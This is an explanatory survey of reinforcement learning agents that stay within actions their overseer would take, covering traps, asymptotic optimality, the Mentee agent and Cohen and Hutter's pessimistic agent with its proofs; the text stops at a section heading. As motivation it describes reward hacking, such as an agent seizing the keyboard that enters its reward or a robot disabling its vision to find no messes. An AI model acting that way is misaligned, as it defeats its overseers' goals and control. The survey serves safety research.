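# Reinforcement learning agents that avoid actions their overseer would not take

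## The problem of irreversible mistakes and the idea of an overseer's bound

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Reward is a number that stands for what the designers want, such as points in a game or a rating from a customer. Learning by trial and error involves making mistakes, and some mistakes are permanent. The agent also pursues the number itself, which can be high even when the designers don't get what they wanted. Since about 2019, several researchers have studied agents that seek reward only through actions a trusted person or program would take, and that hand over control when they are unsure. This report calls the trusted party the overseer, though individual papers use the terms mentor, demonstrator or advisor.

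### How a reinforcement learner works

At each step, the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any possible history.

To compare policies, researchers use value: the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less. Murphy's overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), works through a case with γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.99^15 = 0.86, and after 17 steps it counts as 0.84. An agent with γ = 1 − 1/T in effect plans about T steps ahead, so at ten steps a second a γ of 0.95 gives a horizon of two seconds. Theoretical papers often multiply the whole sum by 1 − γ:

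V = (1 − γ) × E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here E is the expected value and r₁, r₂ and so on are the future rewards. An agent that earns a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1.

Regret is how much less total reward an agent collects than a reference policy would. The reference is often the overseer's policy and sometimes the best possible one. If the overseer would have collected a reward of 900 over 1,000 steps and the agent collects 850, the regret is 50. By the usual standard, an agent has learned its task if its regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, because its average loss per step then shrinks towards zero.

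At the start, the agent does not know which actions bring high reward. It can repeat the best action it has found, or it can explore by trying something whose result it cannot yet predict. If it explores too little, it settles on mediocre actions, so most algorithms with a guarantee on regret try more or less everything. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that this works only if catastrophe is assumed to be impossible. Some theorists assume that no action has irreversible effects, while others assume that someone resets the agent to its starting point after each attempt. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, raise the same objection to the common assumption that an agent can get from any state of the world to any other. In such a world there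 is no real danger, since the agent can recover from every mistake.

### Traps and unintended reward

A trap is a situation in which nothing the agent does next can lead to a good outcome. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example with two possible worlds. In the first, action a earns 1 per step and keeps the agent in its starting state, while action b moves it to a second state where it earns 0 forever. In the other world, the effects of a and b are swapped. Before its first move, the agent has no evidence about which world it is in. The formal proofs that an agent cannot explore safely on its own build on this kind of symmetry.

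Real traps are easy to find. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. Letting the agent make its mistakes in a simulator or a laboratory may not be enough to avoid such traps. Kosoy argues that a simulation may not reflect all the intricacies of the physical world, and Plaut and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general agent will meet new situations after its release, however long it has practised.

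Unintended reward is a different problem, and it can arise where nothing is irreversible. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrated both dangers with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while experimenting with ways to mop. If rewarded for an environment free of messes, it might disable its vision so that it finds none. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) lists actual cases of unintended reward, namely a simulated humanoid that learned a bizarre gait instead of walking, policies that exploited errors in a simulator, and link-selection systems that raised click-through on social media while affecting people in ways the designers did not intend.

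More experience helps an agent recognise traps, but it does not obviously help with unintended reward and may make the problem worse. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent whose operators in Oxford type its reward at a keyboard. Two hypotheses fit the agent's experience equally well: that reward measures how satisfied the operators are, and that reward is whatever number someone enters at the keyboard. If the second is right, the agent's best plan is to take over the keyboard, which researchers call wireheading. An ordinary reward-seeking agent would have reason to try this, if only to find out which hypothesis is right. Cohen and Hutter offer this argument only as informal motivation.

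### Acting only as the overseer has acted

Irreversible mistakes and the exploitation of a badly specified reward both tend to happen in unfamiliar situations. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) treat novelty as a warning sign of both, and they leave exploration to overseers who already know the environment. The agent then avoids the irreversible mistakes that the overseers avoid, and it never exploits a badly specified reward in circumstances that the overseers would not enter.

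An agent that avoids actions its overseer would not take requires less of the overseer than one that relies on a veto, because knowing a safe way to act is easier than knowing every unsafe one. In some earlier schemes, a human watches the agent and blocks dangerous actions, which works only if the human recognises the danger in time. Cohen and Hutter note that a person may fail to see that a long sequence of actions leads to disaster, yet be very unlikely to take those actions unprompted.

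The simplest form of the bound is a lookup table, which Cohen and Hutter suggest may suffice for a weak agent in a simple environment. This approach treats the world as a finite list of states, where the current state contains everything that matters for what happens next. The agent watches the overseer and, in each state, takes only actions that the overseer has already taken there. Among these, it can pick whichever action earns the most reward, so it can do better than an overseer who sometimes chooses badly.

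The rule fails outside toy problems because the same state rarely recurs. A camera with only 100 by 100 black-and-white pixels can produce 2^10,000 different images. Nearly every state is new to the agent, so its list of permitted actions is nearly always empty and it has to keep asking for help forever. Using the whole history instead of the state makes the problem worse, because each history is one step longer than the last and none can recur.

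The rule can also permit too much. Suppose the cleaner the robot learns from has mopped a corridor every night for a year. Then electricians leave a live cable under the carpet, where the robot's sensors do not detect it. The state looks the same to the robot and the table still contains "mop", but mopping is now dangerous. In a changing world, an action the overseer took from a state in the past may no longer be safe.

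So the agent has to generalise. Plaut and colleagues have it use a measure of distance between situations, where the overseer's action in one situation is a less reliable guide to another the further apart they are. Kosoy, Cohen and Hutter instead have the agent weigh explicit hypotheses about the world and the overseer.

### What "would not take" can mean

Once the agent generalises, it has to predict what the overseer would do in situations where it has never seen the overseer act. "Actions the overseer would not take" can then mean three things, and it matters a good deal which one a proof uses. Suppose the cleaning robot earns reward for the area it mops, and could mop more by unplugging equipment and rolling it aside. Unplugging a vending machine does little harm, but unplugging a server might destroy a week's work.

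The weakest bound excludes only actions with zero probability under the overseer's policy. If the human cleaner never unplugs anything, neither does the robot. But if the cleaner unplugs something one night in a hundred, the bound allows the robot to do so every night. The guarantee Cohen and Hutter proved for their 2020 pessimistic agent includes a result about zero-probability actions.

A bound on low-probability actions also limits how often an agent takes them. A robot under such a bound can unplug equipment only about as often as the cleaner does, with some room for deviation. This suits human overseers, who occasionally do most things, including things they regret.

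Both of these bounds refer to the cleaner's actual policy, which the robot does not know. Suppose the office opens a server room where the robot has never seen the cleaner work, and the robot doesn't know whether the cleaner would ever unplug the servers to mop behind them. A permissive robot would unplug them unless it knew that the cleaner never would, while a cautious robot would unplug them only if it knew that the cleaner at least sometimes would. Cohen and colleagues sum up the cautious version as "Don't do anything I might never do". Kosoy's algorithm follows the same principle. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis it has not ruled out. If even one gives the advisor zero probability of taking that action, the algorithm delegates the choice to the advisor, so it asks for help more often than a permissive algorithm would.

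Under any interpretation, the bound is only as reliable as the overseer. But Cohen and colleagues need to trust the overseer only to avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue.

### Weighing hypotheses

In most of these designs, the agent uses Bayesian updating to determine what it can rule out. It starts with a set of hypotheses and gives each a prior weight, with the weights summing to 1. After each observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis had given to the observation, then rescales the weights to sum to 1 again, which gives the posterior weights.

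Suppose the robot starts with two hypotheses about the cleaner, "never unplugs anything" and "unplugs something one night in ten", each with a weight of one half. It watches twenty nights without any unplugging. Under "never", the probability of that record is 1, and under "one in ten" it is 0.9^20, or about 0.12. The posterior weight of "one in ten" is therefore 0.12 / 1.12, about 11 per cent. To predict the next night, the robot can average the hypotheses by weight, which makes a Bayes mixture. The mixture's estimate of the chance of unplugging has fallen from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent, but it is still above zero, even if the cleaner would never do it.

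The same arithmetic applies to world-models, which are hypotheses that predict observations and rewards from the history and the chosen action. The set of world-models can be infinite as long as it is countable, meaning its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on then give every member a positive share of the total. The usual theorems require the set to include the true environment.

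In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed that the list of hypotheses include every one that a computer program can express, each with a prior weight of 2^−length, where length is the size of its program in bits. Every extra bit halves the weight, so a hypothesis whose program is ten bits shorter than another's starts with 1,024 times the weight. The length of the shortest program that computes something is its description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, written K. K is small for a million digits of pi, which a short program can print, and almost certainly large for the results of a million coin tosses.

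Under this prior, past data cannot eliminate simple exceptions that apply only to new situations. Compare "the cleaner never unplugs anything" with "the cleaner never unplugs anything, except in the server room, where everything gets unplugged". If the exception adds ten bits to the program, the longer hypothesis starts with about a thousandth of the weight of the shorter one. Both make the same predictions until someone cleans the server room, so the ratio stays at a thousandth however many nights the robot watches elsewhere. A cautious agent can take such exceptions as a reason to ask for help, but a reward-seeker held to the mixture's predictions can use them as a loophole.

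No computer can calculate Solomonoff's mixture exactly, but theorists use it as an ideal of open-minded reasoning. Ebtekar and Cohen argue that it idealises large neural networks' preference for simple patterns. Whether theorems about the ideal apply to such networks is an empirical question.

### Measuring distance from the overseer

A bound on low-probability actions needs a measure of how far one policy departs from another. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For an agent that takes each action with probability p, and a policy that would take it with probability q, the definition is:

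KL(p‖q) = sum over actions of p × log(p / q)

The quantity measures how much evidence, on average, each of the agent's choices gives an observer that its actions come from p and not from q. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms.

Suppose the cleaner unplugs something with probability 0.01 each night and the robot does so with probability 0.5. Then KL(robot‖cleaner) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99), which is about 1.61 nats, or 2.33 bits. Swapping the two distributions gives KL(cleaner‖robot), which is about 0.64 nats. If the cleaner never unplugs anything, KL(robot‖cleaner) is infinite whenever the robot has any chance of doing so. A finite limit on KL(robot‖cleaner) therefore rules out every action to which the cleaner assigns zero probability.

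A KL limit does not, however, rule out rare actions. Unplugging something with certainty on one particular night uses ln 100, or 4.6 nats, of the robot's allowance. With a lifetime allowance of 5 nats, the robot could do that once and behave exactly like the cleaner on every other night. If it used all 5 nats on one choice, it could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million action to about 40 per cent. How tight a limit is depends on how rare the feared action is and on how many steps the allowance covers.

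In practice, q is usually a base policy, often a model trained to imitate human behaviour, rather than the overseer's true policy. Such a model may assign some probability to actions the humans would never take.

### Origins and kinds of evidence

Agents that ask for help date back at least to the 1990s. Kosoy added a regret bound for worlds with traps, but only for finitely many states, actions and hypotheses. In 2020 Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, partly with Elliot Catt, studied agents that can handle almost any kind of environment but are intractable to compute. Cohen's Oxford thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (2023), brings together an idealised reward-seeker and an idealised imitator, both of which assume the worst when uncertain. Since 2024, Benjamin Plaut, Stuart Russell and co-authors have worked on algorithms that use distances between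 situations instead of Bayesian inference.

The evidence comes from proofs, simulations and experiments on trained models. A proof covers every environment that meets its assumptions, including those with disasters nobody has thought of, which no finite series of tests can do. But the assumptions may not hold, especially the assumption that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses. A simulation shows whether a runnable approximation of the agent behaves as intended in a world small enough for the experimenters to know where the traps are. In 2020, Cohen and colleagues simulated an agent in a simple environment with a weak overseer, and the agent did better than both the overseer and agents designed to explore everything. An experiment on a trained model can show whether the mechanism in a proof also appears in systems like those in use. When Cohen and colleagues trained a language model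 under a KL limit in 2024, they found parts of the mechanism they had predicted, but judged both the model and its training too weak to test the theory directly.

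## Proofs that an agent cannot explore safely on its own

### The Heaven or Hell problem

In Kosoy's example, the good and bad actions are swapped between two possible worlds. In a more extreme version, the first choice is final and fixes the reward at either 1 or 0 for every later step. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Hutter (2000) had already used it in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* to show that no single agent can do well in every environment.

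Since the agent has no evidence about which world it is in, it picks the first action with the same probability p in both. That choice determines all later rewards, so later experience can't help. Over T steps, the agent expects a total reward of pT in one world and (1 − p)T in the other. These add up to T, so in at least one world it expects T/2 or less. An agent that knew which world it was in would collect T, so every algorithm has a regret of at least T/2 in at least one of the worlds.

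Adding a safe third action does not solve the problem. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can always abstain for a reward of 0. If it acts instead, it can gain at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent knows one kind of situation in which acting is better than abstaining. If every situation it meets is very different from that one, a single attempt may lose about as much reward as the agent would miss by abstaining for the whole run, so again no algorithm can guarantee that regret grows more slowly than time.

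Liaw and Plaut found an algorithm that works under the extra assumptions that similar situations yield similar rewards and that situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution. The agent acts only in situations close enough to a familiar one that a mistake would be tolerable, and stops acting where it has evidence that acting is harmful. So an agent can explore safely without an overseer, but only if someone has already given it a safe way to do nothing and a reliable measure of similarity. Even then, the regret bound worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation.

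### Asymptotic optimality

Hutter responded by lowering the standard. The agent had no information to guide its first choice, so he proposed counting a wrong choice as one error rather than as the loss of T rewards. After that, the agent only has to do as well as possible from wherever it ends up.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, turned this idea into formal definitions. Let V*(h) be the highest value that any policy could achieve after history h, and let V(h) be the value of the agent's own policy. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in a given class,

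V*(h) − V(h) → 0 as the history grows.

In environments that involve chance, this must happen with probability 1. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent only needs the average of this gap over its lifetime to approach zero, so it can keep making serious mistakes as long as they become rare. The class of environments usually includes all computable ones, meaning those whose probabilities a computer program could calculate.

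The standard is very lenient in that it counts an agent stuck in hell as optimal, since no policy could do better from there. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledged this and thought it seemed unavoidable for agents that learn in worlds with traps.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic agent with a computable discount function can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) showed that an agent called Inq, which explores at random, can be. Randomness allows the probability of exploring to fall towards zero without exploration ever ending. For example, an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t still explores infinitely often.

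### Why the guarantee leads to destruction

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat*, Cohen and colleagues proved a theorem about what happens to such agents in a dangerous world. It assumes that the agent is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment and that its value in the true environment does not approach the maximum of 1. The second assumption, called the No Heaven Assumption, allows perfect rewards to occur infinitely often, but not to fill nearly all of the agent's planning horizon.

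The main step is a result called the Try Everything Lemma. Suppose a cleaning robot passes the top of a staircase every night, and one of its possible actions there is to drive over the edge. The proof starts by supposing that a strongly asymptotically optimal robot does this only a limited number of times, say three, and derives a contradiction:

1. Imagine a second world that matches the true one until the robot drives over the edge a fourth time, and then pays a reward of 1 forever. If a program can compute the true world, a slightly longer program can compute this one, so the robot's guarantee covers it too.
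2. The robot never makes the fourth attempt, so its experience is the same in both worlds. It never gets any evidence against the second world.
3. In the second world, driving over the edge has a value of 1 every night. By the No Heaven Assumption, the robot's actual value stays below 1 by some fixed margin. The gap never closes, so the robot is not asymptotically optimal in the second world after all.

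The robot therefore has to drive over the edge infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues extend the argument by induction from single actions to plans of any length, provided a program can specify the plan and recognise the recurring situation in which it starts. One of them recalls being bothered as a child that he could never find out whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, which an asymptotically optimal agent would have to test by jumping.

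Suppose a situation keeps recurring in which a certain plan would destroy the agent with probability at least ε. The agent carries out the plan infinitely often, and its chance of surviving N separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^N. If ε is 1 per cent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1 per cent, and that chance approaches zero as the attempts continue. So with probability 1, either the agent is destroyed or the situation stops recurring.

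Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. A person or an autopilot could destroy itself in many ways during ordinary activity, and would have to lose a great deal of capacity before it no longer could. The term would not suit a chess program, which loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself. The proof holds for any definition of destruction, because it shows that any event either happens or becomes inaccessible. The conclusion is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, since opportunities for destruction may continue if they take up a vanishing share of the agent's time.

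The theorem does not predict when an agent will come to harm. It also does not apply to agents without the guarantee, such as AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent. AIXI maximises expected reward over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight, and it may decide that further exploration is not worth the risk.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler Bayesian agent. Its first action always gives a reward of 0.5. Its second gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns a probability of one half to this change never happening. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If it tries again at step 100 and gets 0, the value of any further attempt is at most about 0.455, so it never tries again. If the change comes later, the agent never gets the higher reward. This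 behavior is sensible, but it rules out a guarantee of eventual optimality. Cohen and colleagues conclude that researchers on safe exploration need a different goal.

### Assuming that every mistake can be undone

The usual way around these results is to assume that the agent can recover from anything. *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Regret Bounds for Learning Agents* (2022) calls an environment "communicating" if the agent can get from any state to any other, and defines its diameter D as the expected number of steps the fastest policy takes between the two states that are furthest apart. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent loses at most about D in reward while undoing a mistake, so it can try everything and still recover. Many authors call such environments ergodic, though some reserve the word for a stricter condition. Hutter (2002), in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal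 Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, proved that in ergodic environments with finitely many states, a Bayesian agent's average value converges to the best possible.

Most physical systems break the assumption that every state can be reached from every other. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) gives the example of a robot helicopter, which cannot recover on its own from a crash. The paper proposes that an agent explore only in ways that leave it able to return home with at least a chosen probability. To estimate that probability, the agent needs prior beliefs that link the states it has visited to those it has not. Going out can be unsafe even when the agent knows that a way back exists. In one of the paper's examples, the agent is certain that one of two routes leads home but cannot tell which.

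Resets are the other common form of the assumption, and they can hide how much an agent loses by a fatal mistake. In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) describe a delivery robot that can earn 90 points by a direct route through a crowd or 80 by a longer, safe one. Each direct trip carries a 1 per cent chance that someone destroys the robot. Averaged over many new robots, the direct route earns more, at about 89 points per trip. But a single robot that always takes it will complete only 99 deliveries on average, worth 8,910 points. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip and keeps earning.

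Simulations show the same dependence on resets. In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to move objects on a table, with goals at varying distances from the edge. Without resets, the share of test runs that ended with the object irretrievably on the floor rose from 10 to 95 per cent as the goals moved closer to the edge. The share stayed at zero with resets, and also without them when a shelf caught falling objects within the arm's reach, so the cause was irreversibility and not the difficulty of the task.

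People avoid many fatal mistakes without first making them. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) attributes this to natural reflexes and training by society. Reinforcement learning algorithms have neither and learn about bad states only by visiting them. An overseer can provide some of the missing guidance.

### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues followed their negative theorem with an agent called Mentee, which leaves all exploration to an overseer. Mentee keeps two sets of hypotheses, one about the environment and one about the overseer's policy. At each step it either lets the overseer choose the action or takes the action that maximises expected reward under its current beliefs.

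The probability of asking depends on how much Mentee expects to learn. For a burst of m steps under the overseer's control, it calculates the expected KL divergence of its later beliefs from its present ones. Call this expected information gain G. The probability of handing over control is then

β = sum over m and k of 1/(m²(m + 1)) × min(1, ηG/m)

where η is a constant that sets how readily the agent asks. The number k runs from 0 to m − 1 and says how many steps ago the burst would have started, with G calculated from that point. Bursts of one step can contribute at most 1/2 to β, bursts of two steps 1/6 and bursts of three steps 1/12, and these limits add up to 1 over all lengths. Long bursts matter because some facts come to light only after the overseer has acted for several steps in a row. A simpler schedule, such as asking with probability 1/t, could miss features of the environment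 that show up only at ever rarer moments.

Cohen and colleagues proved two results about Mentee. They assume that the true environment and the overseer's true policy are among its hypotheses, that its initial uncertainty is finite when measured in bits, and that it does not become ever more far-sighted. With probability 1:

- the probability of asking, β, tends to zero;
- Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds the value of following the overseer's policy from the same position.

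The first result holds because Mentee has only a finite amount to learn. If β kept returning above some fixed level, the overseer would keep supplying a fixed amount of information on average, and the total would be infinite. Once the overseer has little left to teach, Mentee can accurately predict the outcomes of both the overseer's policy and its own. If its own were worse, Mentee would notice and change its policy.

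Mentee did better than its overseer in the 2020 simulation. The environment was a 10 by 10 grid with hidden traps, and the overseer knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. The three other agents, including Inq, were asymptotically optimal and explored until they fell into traps. The overseer chose about 7 per cent of Mentee's actions.

Neither theorem guarantees that Mentee is safe. The second compares it with an overseer who starts from Mentee's current position, so an agent already in a trap can satisfy it, just as it can satisfy asymptotic optimality. Cohen and colleagues say that only the exploration is safe, and that Mentee may generalise badly and destroy itself while pursuing reward. Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that, without further assumptions, even an agent that can ask an overseer for help must either keep asking at a steady rate or almost certainly cause a catastrophe.

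### Avoiding a danger without recognising it

Cohen and colleagues think that when an overseer can recognise every dangerous action as it arises, blocking those actions, as humans have done for agents playing Atari games, is better than Mentee's approach because it interferes less with an agent that is otherwise doing well. Mentee is meant for environments too complex for an overseer to recognise every dangerous action.

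Suppose a disaster requires one particular sequence of 20 actions, and an overseer who doesn't know about the danger has a one in ten chance of picking each next action in the sequence. The chance of completing the sequence from a given starting point is 1 in 10^20, so the overseer is very unlikely to cause the disaster.

This protection is weak when the dangerous behaviour is short and ordinary. A cleaner who does not know that bleach and ammonia together give off toxic gas might mix them on any night. Cohen and colleagues therefore want an overseer suited to the task, such as a pilot for flying or a surgeon for surgery.

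Small risks can also add up. If the overseer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster at each request, the chance of at least one disaster in 10,000 requests is about 63 per cent. Mentee's theorem does not limit the total number of requests, because the agent can still make infinitely many even if the probability of a request tends to zero.

The overseer's habits also protect the agent only while the overseer is choosing the actions. Between requests, Mentee can carry out the 20-step sequence itself if its world-models predict a high reward at the end. It may also create a situation the overseer has never faced, in which the overseer's previously safe habits are no longer safe.

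## Proofs about a reward-seeking agent that assumes the worst

Mentee leaves exploration to its overseer, but when it acts on its own, it follows whichever plan has the highest expected reward, even if nobody has tried that plan. In 2020, Cohen and Hutter designed a more careful agent that judges each plan by its worst result among the world-models it still considers plausible, and asks for help when the overseer might do much better. They proved that this agent eventually does at least as well as its overseer and that, with enough pessimism, it will probably never be the first to cause a given event, even one its designers have not thought of.

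### Choosing the best worst case

The agent has a countable set of world-models and updates their weights by Bayes' rule after every step. Before each action, it does the following:

1. It ranks the world-models by posterior weight.
2. Starting from the top, it adds models to a shortlist until their combined weight exceeds a fixed fraction β.
3. For each policy, it finds the lowest value that any shortlisted model predicts. This is the policy's pessimistic value.
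4. It picks the policy with the highest pessimistic value.

As a formula, the chosen policy after a history h is

argmax over policies π of [min over shortlisted models ν of V(π, ν, h)]

where V(π, ν, h) is the value of following π from h onwards if ν is the true world. The designers set β between 0 and 1. Cohen and Hutter call an agent with a β of 0.95 "95% pessimistic".

Suppose the cleaning robot can reach the far wing of the building by its usual route or by a shortcut through the server room. The usual route has value 0.6 under every model. The shortcut has value 1 under a model with weight 0.90. Under another model, with weight 0.08, the robot snags a power cable and the shortcut has value 0. Other models share the remaining 0.02 of the weight.

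With β at 0.85, the first model has enough weight to be the only one on the shortlist. The shortcut's worst case is then 1, so the robot takes the shortcut. With β at 0.95, the robot has to add the second model, which brings the total weight to 0.98. The shortcut's worst case is then 0, so the robot keeps to its usual route.

An agent that maximised expected reward would take the shortcut in both cases, because the shortcut's expected value is at least 0.90. The pessimistic robot gives full weight to every model on the shortlist, however improbable.

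An agent that considered every conceivable model could hardly act, because for any action, some model predicts disaster. Cohen and Hutter mention experiments by Chris Gaskett in 2003 in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Leaving the least probable models off the shortlist allows the agent to take some actions. When β is close to 0, only the most probable model remains, and the agent resembles AIXI.

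### When the agent asks for help

A robot that refuses the shortcut never finds out for itself that the shortcut is safe. It has to learn this from the overseer, so it also keeps a set of hypotheses about the overseer's policy, called overseer-models. It updates their weights only at steps where the overseer chose the action.

At each step, the agent draws one world-model and one overseer-model at random, with probabilities equal to their posterior weights. It then compares three numbers:

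- X is the value of following the drawn overseer-model in the drawn world-model.
- Y is the highest pessimistic value of any policy.
- Z is a random positive number, for example one drawn uniformly between 0 and 2.

The agent asks for help if X > Y + Z. It becomes more likely to ask as the overseer's possible gain over the agent's own cautious plan increases.

In the example with β at 0.95, Y is 0.6. If the robot is sure that the overseer would take the shortcut, it has a 90 per cent chance of drawing the model in which X is 1. It then makes a request when Z is below 0.4, which happens one time in five, so the chance of a request is about 18 per cent per step. If the robot is sure that the overseer would take the usual route, X is 0.6 and it never makes a request.

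Suppose the robot does ask, and the overseer takes the shortcut and earns the full reward. The second model gave this result a probability of zero, so its weight falls to zero. The first model's weight rises to at least 0.90/0.92, or about 0.98, so the shortlist contains only that model. From then on, the robot takes the shortcut without help.

Z must sometimes be very close to zero, so that even a small possible gain can lead to a request. It must also sometimes exceed 1, the largest possible gain, so that the agent keeps choosing some actions for itself.

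The agent also asks whenever Y is 0, which Cohen and Hutter call the zero condition. This happens when, for every policy, at least one shortlisted model predicts that the agent will never receive any reward again. To keep the condition from holding forever, the operators must always give at least some small positive reward. A reward of zero then represents a disaster that the agent considers possible but never observes. Cohen notes in an online post about the design that if the operators failed to give this minimum reward, the performance results would fail but the safety results would still hold.

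### Matching the overseer

The performance results assume that the true environment is among the agent's world-models and that the overseer's true policy is among its overseer-models. Cohen and Hutter proved that, with probability 1:

- the value of the agent's own policy eventually matches or exceeds the value of the overseer's policy from the same position, apart from a gap that shrinks to zero;
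- the probability of asking for help tends to zero.

Mentee has the same two guarantees, so pessimism does not make the agent perform worse than its overseer in the long run. The agent can still favour the better of two actions that the overseer picks equally often, so pessimism does not turn it into a copy of the overseer.

The proof starts from a lemma that every world-model on the shortlist eventually becomes accurate about the results of the actions the agent actually takes. This is because, as evidence accumulates, each model either comes to agree with the true environment about those results or loses all its weight.

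Suppose the overseer's policy beat the agent's by some fixed margin infinitely often. The weights of the true environment and the true overseer policy almost surely never approach zero, so the agent would keep drawing both together and asking for help with at least some fixed probability. Sometimes it would ask many times in a row, and so it would see enough of the overseer's behaviour for the whole shortlist to become accurate about the next k steps under the overseer's policy.

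If the overseer's advantage lay within those k steps, then following the overseer for k steps would have a higher pessimistic value than the agent's own plan. But the agent always picks the plan with the highest pessimistic value, so the advantage must lie more than k steps ahead. The same argument works for every k. However, rewards more than k steps ahead can add at most γ^k to a policy's value. With γ at 0.99, this bound is below 0.01 after 500 steps. For a large enough k, it is smaller than the supposed margin, which is a contradiction.

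The proof gives no rate for either result, so the agent could take any amount of time to catch up with its overseer. Cohen and Hutter would have preferred finite bounds, but traps rule out regret bounds in general environments, and the only finite bounds they knew of for such environments were on prediction errors. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that under Solomonoff's prior, an agent's confidence in a claim about the whole future, such as "no reward will ever be negative", can grow more slowly than any computable function.

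As with Mentee, the number of requests may be infinite. Only the requests that the zero condition triggers are certain to stop eventually.

### Never being the first to cause an event

The main safety result concerns unprecedented events. An event is any set of histories, where a history is the agent's record up to and including an action. The event happens when the agent's current history belongs to the set. For example, "the robot unplugs a server" is an event if the unplugging can be identified from the robot's record of its actions and camera images. An event is unprecedented if it has not yet happened in the agent's lifetime.

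Let E be an event, μ the true environment and w(μ) its prior weight. Cohen and Hutter's "Probably Respecting Precedent" theorem gives a lower limit on the probability that the agent is never the first to cause E:

P ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c_E × w(μ))

Here c_E is a positive constant that depends on E. If E ever happens, then with at least this probability the overseer chose the action that first made it happen.

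The proof relies on an imaginary world, as the Try Everything Lemma does. In the lemma, a robot has to try driving over the edge of a staircase because there is an imaginary world in which this leads to perfect reward. Here, the agent avoids causing E because the imaginary world is one in which E puts an end to all reward.

1. Take the true environment μ and make a copy, μ_E, that behaves identically until E happens and then pays a reward of 0 forever. If a program can check for E quickly enough, μ_E is also among the agent's world-models. Let c_E be its prior weight divided by that of μ.
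2. As long as E has not happened, μ and μ_E give the same probability to everything the agent observes. Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same factor, so their ratio stays at c_E.
3. If the posterior weight of μ_E is greater than 1 − β, then μ_E must be on the shortlist. All the other models together weigh less than β, and the agent keeps adding models until the total exceeds β.
4. With μ_E on the shortlist, any policy whose next action causes E has a pessimistic value of 0. If another policy has a positive pessimistic value, the agent prefers it. If none does, the zero condition makes the agent ask for help. Either way, the agent does not cause E itself.

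The agent can therefore be the first to cause E only if the weight of μ_E falls to 1 − β or below. That weight is c_E times the weight of μ, the true environment, so it remains to bound how far the weight of μ can fall. It can fall when a false model, by chance, predicts a run of observations better than μ does.

Cohen and Hutter look at 1 divided by the weight of the true model, μ. This quantity is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value. Suppose μ and one rival model each have a weight of 0.5, so the quantity is 2. A lamp is about to turn red or green, and the probability of red is 0.5 under μ and 0.9 under the rival. If the lamp turns red, the weight of μ falls to 0.25/0.70, or about 0.36, and the quantity rises to 2.8. If it turns green, the weight rises to 0.25/0.30, or about 0.83, and the quantity falls to 1.2. Since μ is true, both colours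 are equally likely, so the expected next value is the average of 2.8 and 1.2, which is 2.

In the general proof, each observation multiplies the quantity by that observation's probability under the Bayes mixture divided by its probability under μ. The expected factor is the sum of the possible factors, each weighted by the probability of its observation under μ. The probabilities under μ cancel, leaving the sum of the mixture's probabilities, which is 1.

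Doob's inequality limits the chance that a non-negative martingale ever grows large. For example, a gambler who plays only fair games and cannot go into debt has at most a 1/c chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by c, because otherwise the gambler could profit on average by stopping when that happened. Likewise, the chance that the weight of μ ever falls to w(μ)/c is at most 1/c.

The agent is safe as long as the weight of μ stays above (1 − β)/c_E. Setting w(μ)/c equal to this level gives c = c_E × w(μ)/(1 − β). The chance that the weight ever falls to this level is at most 1/c, which is the term subtracted from 1 in the theorem.

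This limit applies to the agent's whole lifetime, however long it is. That is a much stronger guarantee than a limit on the risk at each step, because small risks add up over time.

### How close to 1 β has to be

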